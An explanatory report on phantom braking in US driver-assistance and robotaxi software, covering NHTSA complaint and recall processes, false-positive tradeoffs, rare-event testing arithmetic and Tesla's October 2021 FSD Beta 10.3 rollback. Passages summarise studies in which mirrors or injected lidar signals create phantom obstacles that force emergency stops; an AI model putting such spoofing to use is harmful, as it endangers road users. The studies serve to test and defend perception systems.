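# What phantom-braking investigations show about finding AI failures after release

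## How a driver's complaint becomes a recall in the United States

Phantom braking happens when driver-assistance or self-driving software brakes although nothing ahead requires it. Car owners use the term in complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The main public cases date from 2017 to 2026 and involve both family cars and robotaxis. They provide an unusually detailed record of how people find faults in AI software after its release. Makers of general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and software agents, also have to find faults after release.

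NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed an investigation of Tesla cars, combines many complaints to NHTSA and Tesla into a typical account. A driver is using cruise control on a sunny, fast road with shadows across it and no vehicle ahead in the lane. The car brakes, losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. The driver overrides the brakes by pressing the accelerator, and the car carries on without having stopped or left its lane. Nobody is hurt, and a mechanic would probably find no broken part. Whether such an event leads to a recall depends on who hears about it and on what the law counts as a defect.

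### Which system did the braking

Three kinds of system can brake when there is no hazard. Adaptive cruise control, which the driver switches on, holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when it predicts a crash, whether or not cruise control is on. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within set conditions.

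A driver can sometimes tell emergency braking from sudden slowing under cruise control. NHTSA noted that emergency braking in the Tesla cars comes with audible and visual collision warnings, and it treated the sudden slowing as a separate matter. Earlier in the same investigation, the agency had separated the two less firmly. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2024) listed emergency braking among the systems in question "as relevant" and counted unnecessary emergency braking as one form of the alleged defect.

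Regulators also classify these systems by level, using a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels for crash reporting. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged in driving. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. Adaptive cruise control is therefore Level 1 on its own and part of a Level 2 system when the car also steers. Emergency braking on its own does not reach Level 1 because it acts only for a moment.

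Any of these systems may contain a learned component, which is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. For example, a network might mark the vehicles and people in a camera image while other code determines whether to brake. A false positive, the detection of a hazard that is not there, can start in a sensor, the network or the code that merges the signals. Unnecessary braking can also come from a written rule that triggers braking too readily after a correct detection.

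Public records seldom establish which of these was at fault. In the Tesla case, NHTSA observed only that some of the company's complaint and field data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That links the problem to a change in the whole system but doesn't identify the component responsible. A neural network is named in the record of Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that drives a parked car to its owner, but as part of the repair. Electrek reported that the last of six updates added object detections from a separate neural network in November 2025. Attribution, the work of establishing which component or change caused an unwanted behaviour, mostly happens inside the companies, if it happens at all.

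### How word of a fault reaches the regulator

The driver on the sunny road can file a complaint, officially a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, through NHTSA's website or telephone hotline. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, staff review every complaint but do not contact every complainant, and anyone can search the complaints by keyword. On the form, owners indicate whether the agency may share their details with the manufacturer.

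Driver complaints are especially useful for investigating phantom braking because they include events without a collision. However, they don't include the car's own data. A driver can describe the road, the weather and the jolt, but can't know what the software detected. The complaints also don't show how many other drivers had the same experience and never reported it, which limits what we can conclude from the number of complaints.

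Manufacturers supply a second stream of data, known as early-warning reporting. According to an old set of NHTSA slides, it includes warranty data, property-damage claims, complaints made to the company, and field reports, which are written accounts of trouble from dealers, fleets and company staff. The system predates modern driver assistance, and NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that justifies the separate crash-reporting order, describes its gaps. Early-warning reports of deaths and injuries arrive quarterly and do not identify which vehicles have Level 2 or automated driving systems. A company need not report even a fatal crash unless a third party has made a claim or alleged a defect. Low-volume manufacturers need not report injuries, and robotaxi operators need not report anything unless they also qualify as manufacturers.

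Much of this data is also closed to the public. NHTSA's public data includes death and injury reports, property-damage claims and production numbers for light vehicles, but not field reports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), which opened an investigation of two Honda models, lists 46 owner complaints. Field reports also helped prompt the case, but the box for them contains only "CONF", for confidential.

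The third channel is the Standing General Order. NHTSA first issued it in 2021 because timely notice of crashes had been limited and inconsistent across companies, according to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The manufacturers, developers and operators named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if a Level 2 or automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The current thresholds date from the third amendment, which NHTSA issued on 24 April 2025, effective 16 June 2025.

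| Outcome | Level 2 system engaged | Automated driving system engaged |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
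| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where the car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |
| Hard braking with no impact | No report | No report |

Most phantom braking falls in the last row. Under the order, a car is "involved" in a crash if its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. If the car on the sunny road brakes and the one behind runs into it, that therefore counts as a crash. But if a Level 2 system was engaged and the only result was a crumpled bumper, the manufacturer does not have to report it. If the driver was using adaptive cruise control without automated steering, or if emergency braking acted alone, the order does not cover the event,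 however severe the crash.

The 2025 amendment loosened the reporting rules. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. They also had to file monthly even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA defended the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days, and that companies tended to call the agency directly about the worst crashes. It estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year complying, down from 31,319.

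The reporting duty and these thresholds last until April 2028, three years from the date of issue. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for the amended data collection, after a consultation that drew fourteen comments, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

Even for the crashes it covers, the order yields uneven data. A robotaxi generally records a lot of data and sends it to the company quickly. A privately owned car with a Level 2 system may record little, and its maker may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. NHTSA therefore warns that a company with good telemetry (data sent wirelessly from the car) may report more crashes than a company without it simply because it knows about more of them. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so these reports alone aren't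 enough to calculate crash rates.

A company may also redact three fields on the form by claiming confidentiality: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. Those are close to the three most useful fields for working out why a car braked. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly made such redactions, in reports on its Full Self-Driving software. They urged the agency to collect mileage and to require reports of incidents without a crash, including "sudden or unplanned stoppages." The redactions were still an issue that November, when Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from the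 federal records.

NHTSA states in the order that it will still consider events without a crash and may open investigations as warranted. But the companies have no standing duty under the order to report these events, so the agency has to learn of them from owners, from early-warning data or by asking the companies.

### From complaint to investigation

Within NHTSA, the reports go to the Office of Defects Investigation, or defects office, which has a staff of more than 90, according to an NHTSA guide. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. Staff consider how often a problem seems to occur and how severe the consequences could be, and more of one can make up for less of the other. NHTSA opened the Honda investigation based on 46 complaints, which included three crashes and two injuries. It opened the Tesla investigation based on 354 complaints, none involving a crash, according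 to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022).

NHTSA opens each investigation with a short public document, called a resume, that records what prompted the case. A review of owner complaints prompted the investigation into Tesla's phantom braking, while complaints and early-warning field reports prompted the one into Honda's. Crash reports under the Standing General Order prompted a different Tesla investigation, which NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers. This roughly fits the thresholds, since collisions reach the agency through the order and braking without a collision does not.

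The first formal stage is usually a preliminary evaluation, in which the defects office tries to establish the scope and severity of the problem from limited information. Its main tool is the information request, a letter that the manufacturer must answer or face civil penalties. In its 2024 letter to Tesla, for example, NHTSA asked for the software, firmware and hardware versions on the cars over time, with the release date, purpose and expected effectiveness of each. For every complaint or field report, it asked for the speed before and after braking, the average and maximum deceleration, whether emergency braking had activated, whether video existed, and what target the system had detected.

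That last item is the one in the letter that comes closest to identifying a cause. The answer could show that a car braked for, say, a vehicle that was not there, but not why the software reported one. The agency does not ask directly in any of the five numbered requests whether a learned component was responsible. The company sends its answers to the agency and can claim confidentiality for them.

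A preliminary evaluation can end in a recall, in closure, or in an upgrade to an engineering analysis. In this second stage, the defects office does detailed technical work, often sends another information request, and can get help from NHTSA's own vehicle test centre. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. The older slides list targets of four and 12 months. Hard cases can take much longer, and the preliminary evaluation of Tesla's phantom braking lasted more than four years.

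### The legal test, the recall and the check on the repair

The legal question behind all these stages is whether the vehicle has a safety defect. Under the Safety Act, which gives NHTSA its powers, that means a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" of accidents because of the vehicle's design, construction or performance, or an unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. A recall does not require a broken part, because the Act covers performance and NHTSA treats driver-assistance and automated driving systems, including their software, as motor vehicle equipment. It does require a judgement that the risk is unreasonable, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for that, so a car can indisputably and repeatedly brake for no reason without having a safety defect in law.

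Manufacturers must decide for themselves whether their products contain a safety defect, without waiting for the agency. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, an industry guide from the law firm Honigman, says that the Act makes this an affirmative duty and that most recalls begin with a manufacturer's decision, not a federal investigation. NHTSA can also order a recall. In either case, the manufacturer must file a public report, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an archived page from the agency.

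Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety rules governs this recall report, in which the company describes the defect, its cause, how the problem came to light, and the remedy. The company must file the report within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, so disputes over late recalls are usually about when it should have made that determination. NHTSA's enforcement actions include consent orders with Takata, for failing to notify the agency of a defect in time, and with Hyundai and Kia, for late recalls.

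For software, the remedy is often an over-the-air update, which the company sends to the car wirelessly. The owner does not have to visit a dealer and may hardly notice the update. NHTSA uses a type of investigation called a recall query, with a target of eight months, to examine whether a recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy works. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that by November 2026 regulators were investigating whether a software fix for Waymo's robotaxis had been effective, after further reports of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

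Many investigations end without a recall, but that does not mean NHTSA has ruled out a defect. When it closed the Tesla case, the agency cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", said that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect existed, and reserved the right to act again. Electrek reported a similar reservation in the Smart Summon case, which the agency closed because incidents were few and mild. The agency words its closings this way because the defects office uses a preliminary evaluation to decide whether a problem deserves more of its time, and the information comes largely from the manufacturer and from owners who chose to write. To find that no defect existed, the office would have to rule out an unreasonable risk across the whole fleet, 695,000 cars in the Tesla case, while the software on those cars kept changing.

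### Four questions for each case

These cases differ so much in vehicle, software and outcome that they are hard to compare directly. It helps to ask of each one who noticed the behaviour, what the company or the regulator blamed for it, what the company changed, and who checked that the change worked.

Public documents don't always show how a defect was found, what caused it, how it was fixed and whether the fix worked. The opening resume of an investigation shows how NHTSA learned of the problem, though the company may have known earlier. The company describes the cause and remedy in its recall report, which exists only if there is a recall. Tesla released two firmware updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected deceleration, but the investigation closed without a recall, so the company never had to file a public statement of the cause it was correcting. The public record often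 doesn't show whether a fix worked unless NHTSA opens a recall query or owners start complaining again.

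## Why cars brake for nothing, and why testing before release misses it

A car with automatic braking detects danger through a series of estimates, from a raw sensor signal to a predicted collision, and an error in any of them can make the car brake. *Phantom braking in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a Norwegian study, reviewed the owner's manuals of eight car models from 2019 onwards and found that they contained information about unexpected braking, so carmakers know it can happen.

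### From sensor to brake

Most cars detect obstacles with cameras, radar or both, and many robotaxis add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Metal returns a strong echo whether it is part of a lorry or a plate lying flat on the road. Many older car radars also measure height poorly, so a metal bridge above the road can look much like a stopped vehicle on it. A dark shadow across the lane may look like an object to a camera. The typical Tesla account that NHTSA compiled includes shadows on the road, although that doesn't prove that they caused the braking.

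*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested how a real car responds to false signals. The car ran Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, with a safety driver aboard only for emergencies. The researchers used mirrors to produce laser reflections where no object stood. When the phantom object appeared only a few metres from the car, the software immediately ordered an emergency stop. When it appeared earlier, the car slowed briefly before stopping. Because the researchers created the reflections on purpose, the trials show that a false signal can stop a car but not how often this happens on ordinary roads.

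Next, the software groups the signals into objects and labels them, often with a neural network. In the mirror trials it labelled one phantom a vehicle and another an unknown object, and it stopped the car for both. Braking for unknown objects makes sense, because nobody can train a network on everything that might fall off a lorry. But it also means a false signal can stop the car without resembling any particular object.

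Tracking software then links the detections from one moment to the next and estimates each object's distance and speed. False obstacles often flicker rather than staying in view as real ones usually do. In a simulation, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) inserted phantom obstacles in front of a car, which triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Software that ignored anything so brief would have prevented most of this false braking, but it would also have delayed braking for real obstacles by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about nine metres.

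The simulated braking was often hard. Peak deceleration exceeded 6.5 metres per second squared, about two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity, in 29.4% of the false braking events, compared with 4.8% under normal conditions. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately after the braking.

A car can also brake unnecessarily for a real object if its software underestimates the distance. Many systems rely on the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Suppose a car is closing at 20 metres per second on an object 40 metres away, and its software brakes when less than 1.8 seconds remain. The true time is 2 seconds, so the car should not brake yet. If the software underestimates the distance by a fifth, it calculates 32 metres and 1.6 seconds, and the car brakes. In the same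 simulation study, underestimated distances raised the frequency of emergency braking by 46.2%.

An object matters only if the car is going to hit it, so the software also has to predict paths. On a bend, a parked car can be straight ahead even though the road curves away from it. Predicting the paths of other road users is even harder, and the Cruise and Zoox robotaxi cases involved errors in doing so.

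Finally, the software sends a brake command if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Some cars treat steering as a sign that the driver is paying attention, and suppress the braking. The safety drivers in *Will it stop?* (2026), which compared emergency braking with adaptive cruise control on a Dutch test track, therefore steered as little as possible during the emergency-braking runs.

### Bridges and railway crossings: the Nissan Rogue

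Owner complaints rarely show which link in this chain failed, but they are better evidence of where cars brake. The Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate emergency braking in 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogue SUVs. Its *Petition for Defect Investigation* (2019) drew on 87 owner complaints.

One Michigan owner's car braked twice on a road that runs under a highway bridge. The owner took it to the dealer both times, and on the second visit Nissan's engineers said the system had worked as intended. A New York owner's car stopped on a railway crossing, and the owner got it moving before a train came. In Virginia, a car stopped abruptly at a metal surface on a private driveway. The Center for Auto Safety also listed traffic lights and parking structures as possible triggers, and noted that several of the cars were on slopes. A slope could matter because it can point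 the sensor at a bridge the car will pass under or at the road itself.

Nissan confirmed some of this in its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019), which told dealers that January that the cars might, in rare instances, brake unnecessarily at "certain types of railroad crossings and metal overpasses". In August, its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) explained that the radar and driver-assistance software could misread road features as obstacles. Dealers would reprogram both, which took about an hour.

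The Michigan owner was right about the bridge but probably wrong to blame the front camera, since Nissan's repair concerned the radar. Nissan's explanation is incomplete, because many complaints describe braking on an open road with nothing in sight. The explanation doesn't mention a neural network either, so the Rogue is evidence about false positives in general, not about learned components.

In the summer of 2018, Nissan had told dealers how to repair the cars, but owners could get the update free only while their basic warranty lasted. The August 2019 campaign, which was still not a recall, dropped that condition and covered about 583,000 vehicles.

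By then Nissan had received 750 complaints about false braking. NHTSA had received 129, according to its *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019), and only 36 complaints appeared in both sets. The two sets together alleged 14 crashes and five injuries, such as whiplash and bruising. NHTSA granted the petition that September and opened a preliminary evaluation, partly to judge whether Nissan's campaign was suitable. *NHTSA Defect Investigations for the 2019 Nissan Rogue*, an undated page on a consumer complaints site, lists the investigation as pending.

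### Fewer false alarms, more missed hazards

Engineers could stop a car from braking under bridges by raising its threshold for detecting a hazard, but the car would then miss more real hazards. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* explains this tradeoff between false positives and missed hazards using signal detection theory, which describes how any detector separates signals from noise.

Suppose that in one month a fleet of cars meets 1,000 real hazards and 10 million harmless objects, such as bridges, shadows and parked cars. These numbers are invented for illustration.

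| Threshold | Hazards braked for | Hazards missed | False braking events | Share of all braking that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 10,000 | 91% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 51% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 100 | 11% |

At the medium setting, the cars brake for only one harmless object in 10,000, but false braking is still slightly more common than justified braking because harmless objects vastly outnumber hazards. Moving to the high setting prevents 900 false braking events but causes the cars to miss 150 more hazards. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and missing a pedestrian is usually far worse than a jolt.

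Better sensors or better detection can reduce both false braking and missed hazards, but changing the threshold for braking reduces one and increases the other. Nissan promised fewer false activations in its bulletins without explaining whether the new software recognised bridges better or just braked less readily. If it braked less readily, complaints would fall while the car became worse at avoiding crashes.

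Deciding whether to brake is harder at high speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 90 mph needs about four times the distance it needs at 45 mph. Its software therefore has to decide while the object is much further away and the evidence is weaker.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measured both kinds of error for a proposed backup brake in simulation. In trials with objects crossing the car's path, the brake activated in 799 of 71,497 cases where no braking was needed, or 1.12%. It also failed to activate in 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, about 24%. The designers accepted those misses because an unneeded emergency stop disrupts the car's planned motion and because they expected the main driving system to handle most crossings first. Even at 1.12%, a car that met ten crossings a day where no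 braking was needed would brake unnecessarily about every nine days.

In another set of trials, the vehicle ahead braked. The system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. Braking was unnecessary in just 18 cases, and the system braked in four of them, but 18 cases are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate. The Dutch test-track study has a similar bias. Every scenario put a stationary dummy vehicle in the car's lane, and a run succeeded if the car stopped in time. Tests like these can reveal missed hazards, but a car that braked constantly for no reason might do well in them.

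The argument for tolerating some false braking is that emergency braking prevents crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, estimated in 2020 that cars with emergency braking have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes. In 2022 it estimated that versions that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. These figures are for older cars, and the systems have since changed.

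False braking can also reduce this benefit by leading drivers to switch the system off. One Rogue owner reported that the service department had advised keeping it off until a software fix arrived. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, found that drivers were more likely to disengage the company's driver-assistance system after harsh braking. One driver didn't use it for about a month after the car slowed from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather.

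### What the US standard tests

When the Center for Auto Safety filed its petition, no federal standard governed how well automatic emergency braking had to work. NHTSA issued one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, in May 2024. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the agency estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries.

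*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), mostly concerns missed hazards, with tests in which the car must avoid hitting a dummy vehicle or pedestrian. It also includes two tests for false activation, which is braking without a hazard. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart, in the lanes on either side. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to any braking by the driver.

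That limit still allows braking that drivers would notice. A car that loses 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of what Tesla drivers typically describe, slows at an average of about 0.15 g and could pass. Consumer Reports wanted the limit set at zero. NHTSA replied that very light automatic braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

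The test conditions also leave out most of the Rogue's triggers. Testers may not drive under bridges, overhead signs or gantries. The track must be dry and uniform, with a slope of no more than 1%, and testers avoid rain, fog and driving towards a low sun. These restrictions make the results repeatable, but they remove the bridges and hills that appear in the owners' complaints and leave the steel plate as the only metal trigger.

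NHTSA accepted that the two tests were "by no means comprehensive" and that it could not test every situation. Carmakers and suppliers argued against having the tests at all, because a car tuned to pass two known tests might still brake falsely everywhere else. The agency kept the tests as a minimum, mainly to stop old faults from returning, and warned that excessive false braking might count as a safety defect. So for most causes of phantom braking, the main federal check comes after the cars are on sale.

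NHTSA also considered requiring cars to record data whenever emergency braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, supported recording, but several manufacturers objected. Volkswagen argued that judging whether braking was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA dropped the idea, noting that it can demand whatever data companies already collect. That power doesn't help when a car records nothing.

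The standard will also make false braking harder for drivers to avoid. Manufacturers may not provide a control that turns off emergency braking, except in narrow cases such as towing and some off-road modes.

Carmakers don't yet have to comply with FMVSS 127, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking. In November 2024, NHTSA made minor changes to it after industry petitions, including a correction to a pedestrian test. By April 2026, a lawsuit and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when the standard would apply and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently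 avoid contact at high speed or in low light, and asked the public for data on false-positive braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The technology is already on the road despite the delay. Twenty manufacturers have now fitted emergency braking, under a voluntary commitment, to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

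### The arithmetic of rare events

Manufacturers can test far more widely than the standard requires, including on public roads. But false braking can be too rare to show up in a test fleet and still happen often across all the cars on the road. The rates below are illustrative, not measurements of any real car.

Suppose a car brakes falsely once in every 100,000 miles on average, and a company drives it 30,000 miles before release. The expected number of false braking events during testing is 30,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.3. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that the test drivers see none is e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 74%.

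Suppose the company sells 400,000 of these cars and each travels 1,000 miles a month. Together they cover 400 million miles a month and brake falsely about 4,000 times, or more than 130 times a day.

A clean test rules out very high rates, and the rule of three gives the approximate limit. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so if *p* were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a clean result would be below 5%.

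| Test miles | Chance of no events if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 miles | Upper limit on the rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 74% | 1 in 10,000 miles |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 in 33,000 miles |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1 in 333,000 miles |

After 30,000 miles without false braking, the company could only be confident that the rate was below about one in 10,000 miles. At that rate, the 400,000 cars would brake falsely 40,000 times a month.

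By the same arithmetic, a car that crosses a steel plate on a test track 60 times without braking could still brake falsely at one plate in 20.

Each software update may also change how the car behaves. If an update doubled the rate to two events per 100,000 miles, a 30,000-mile test would still record no events about 55% of the time. A company could easily test both versions, see no events in either test, and conclude that they were equally good. Across the fleet, the monthly total would rise from 4,000 events to 8,000.

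Real roads differ from these assumptions, mostly in ways that make testing less informative. False braking is more common on some roads than others. The Michigan owner's car braked twice on the same road, while another Rogue might never pass a bridge of that type. If the test routes don't include the trigger, extra miles on them won't reveal the fault.

A company is more likely to catch false braking before release if it seeks out known triggers. Driving under 1,000 different metal bridges would reveal far more about bridges than 30,000 ordinary miles would, but testers first have to suspect that bridges are a trigger. Mitsubishi told NHTSA that predicting every false-positive scenario is impossible, and the open-road complaints about the Rogue suggest that it was right. Customers find the remaining triggers by driving the cars in more places than any company can test.

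Someone still has to collect reports of these events before a pattern can emerge. In Europe, where emergency braking became mandatory on all new cars in July 2024, one driver described a crash to local media, and hundreds of drivers of various brands then came forward. By mid-2025 there were more than 300 detailed accounts, many about abrupt braking on motorways or clear roads, according to Brussels Signal (2026). France's transport ministry has opened a national investigation and plans its own tests, according to the magazine Autotouring. Several drivers told the magazine they had never reported their phantom braking to the authorities, and one explained that it had been "only" a big scare in the end.

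## A Tesla software release of October 2021, withdrawn within a day

In October 2021 Tesla released a software update that caused cases of phantom braking. It traced the fault and began sending out a repair less than two days after the release. The update was for Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version of a Level 2 system that drives a route through city streets while the driver supervises. Tesla gave its account of the episode in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which the company amended that December.

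### From Saturday night to Monday morning

Drivers knew the release, firmware 2021.36.5.2, as FSD Beta 10.3, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Tesla planned to release it on Friday 22 October but delayed it because its own testers found a problem with left turns at traffic lights, Electrek reported. In the release notes, which Gizmodo described from a screenshot, Tesla promised better estimates of the speed of crossing objects and fewer false slowdowns.

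Tesla began the release late on Saturday. On Sunday morning customers started reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking. Some cars braked constantly even at a safe distance behind other vehicles, and drivers online called the update "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. Less than a day after the release, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a temporary return to version 10.2 (NDTV, 2021). But testers received an ordinary production version without FSD Beta, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers*. Tesla sent it over the mobile network, even to cars without Wi-Fi.

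By Sunday evening Tesla's engineers had reproduced the fault, identified its cause and written a corrected release. Teams tested it overnight and could not reproduce the fault. On Monday morning, 25 October, Tesla began sending it out. Some owners had been driving without emergency braking until then. Tesla turned emergency braking and warnings back on in the cars that installed the new release.

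Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday and filed its report with NHTSA on Friday. In that report, Tesla said that the release had reached 11,704 cars and that all but 17 already had the correction. It later amended the total to 11,728 and reported that every car had the correction by 12 November. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

In two days, Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might have been about this fault, one for every 300 cars. Nissan and NHTSA together had 843 separate complaints for the Rogue, about one for every 690 vehicles in Nissan's campaign, but those had built up since the cars went on sale. The comparison is rough, because people who volunteer to test software are probably quicker to report a problem than other drivers.

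### Why Tesla recalled cars it had already repaired

On 12 October, eleven days before the release, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about a different over-the-air update. The agency was investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and in late September Tesla had sent out software that better detected emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA asked whether Tesla would file a recall for that change and, if not, why. It reminded the company that a manufacturer that fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update must also file a recall notice within the usual five working days.

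Tesla described the 10.3 recall as voluntary, but the letter gave it a strong reason to file. Only 17 cars still needed the correction, so the recall did little to repair the fleet. It mainly put the cause on the public record, where it was needed. The Verge's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ beta has an ‘assertive’ driving mode* (January 2022) attributed the withdrawal to left turns at traffic lights, apparently confusing the braking with the problem Tesla had caught before release. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, holds a copy of that article.

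### How a sleeping chip made cars brake

Tesla's driving computer had two chips, and one could sleep in a low-power state while the car was parked in Sentry Mode, which monitors for intruders, or Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready for its owner to call it. Release 10.3 introduced an error that could break communication between the chips when the car woke from either mode.

Tesla said the neural networks that processed video on the sleeping chip then ran "less consistently than expected". This inconsistency could produce negative velocities for nearby vehicles, which could set off collision warnings and emergency braking.

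Tesla didn't explain how irregular running led to negative velocities. The software may calculate an object's velocity from its change of position between video frames. If so, late or missing results could make it get the direction of movement wrong.

A negative velocity would make a car brake because the vehicle ahead would appear to be reversing towards it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another car at the same speed. The gap is constant, so there is no collision to predict. If the software calculates the other car's velocity as −5 metres per second, the gap appears to be closing at 35 metres per second, and the time to collision is 45 ÷ 35, or about 1.3 seconds. A system that brakes when less than 1.8 seconds remain would brake hard, even though it had detected a real car and measured the distance correctly. These numbers are invented, but they fit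 the reports of braking at a safe following distance.

The networks produced the false velocities, but the cause was a fault in ordinary software. The corrected release repaired the communication between the chips, and Tesla mentioned no retraining of the networks. An engineer who saw only the false velocities could reasonably have suspected the networks and trained them on more examples of traffic, which would not have fixed the fault.

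More than one thing could be called the cause. Tesla named the part that had changed and that it then repaired, which is the natural choice after a bad update. But the same break in communication might have been harmless if the braking software had rejected stale or implausible velocities, so the lack of such a check could also be a weakness.

All the public evidence for this explanation comes from Tesla, which published no logs or test results with it. All 39 reports arrived on 24 and 25 October, which suggests that the correction worked, but the count stopped at 27 October, even in the December filing. The 100% installation figure shows only that the correction reached the cars. Complaints of phantom braking in Teslas rose after the recall (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2022), though at least one owner who complained to NHTSA (2021) did not have FSD.

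### What made the cause quick to find

The trouble began within hours of the release of version 10.3, and Tesla's records showed which cars had the new software. Few explanations other than the update could fit that pattern, so Tesla's engineers could start with whatever differed between version 10.3 and the previous version.

The increase in false braking was also large enough to be obvious. At the illustrative rate of one false braking event per 100,000 miles, 11,728 cars each driving 1,000 miles a month would have about eight events in two days, and drivers would report only some of them. Tesla received 39 reports. If the release had only doubled the rate, there would have been about 16 events, and Tesla might have taken weeks to notice.

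The drivers were unusually attentive. They had asked to join the test, and Tesla gave priority to those with a high "Safety Score", its rating of how carefully they drove. Drive Tesla Canada reported that Tesla expanded the test with this release, so many drivers were new to FSD Beta, but they didn't need experience with an earlier version to notice sudden hard braking. Tesla was better placed than the regulator to hear from them. On the same day as its letter about emergency lights, NHTSA (2021) ordered Tesla to hand over any non-disclosure agreements with FSD testers, after reports that these discouraged testers from criticising the software. The agency worried that such agreements could keep safety complaints from reaching it. Many testers still complained publicly about this release.

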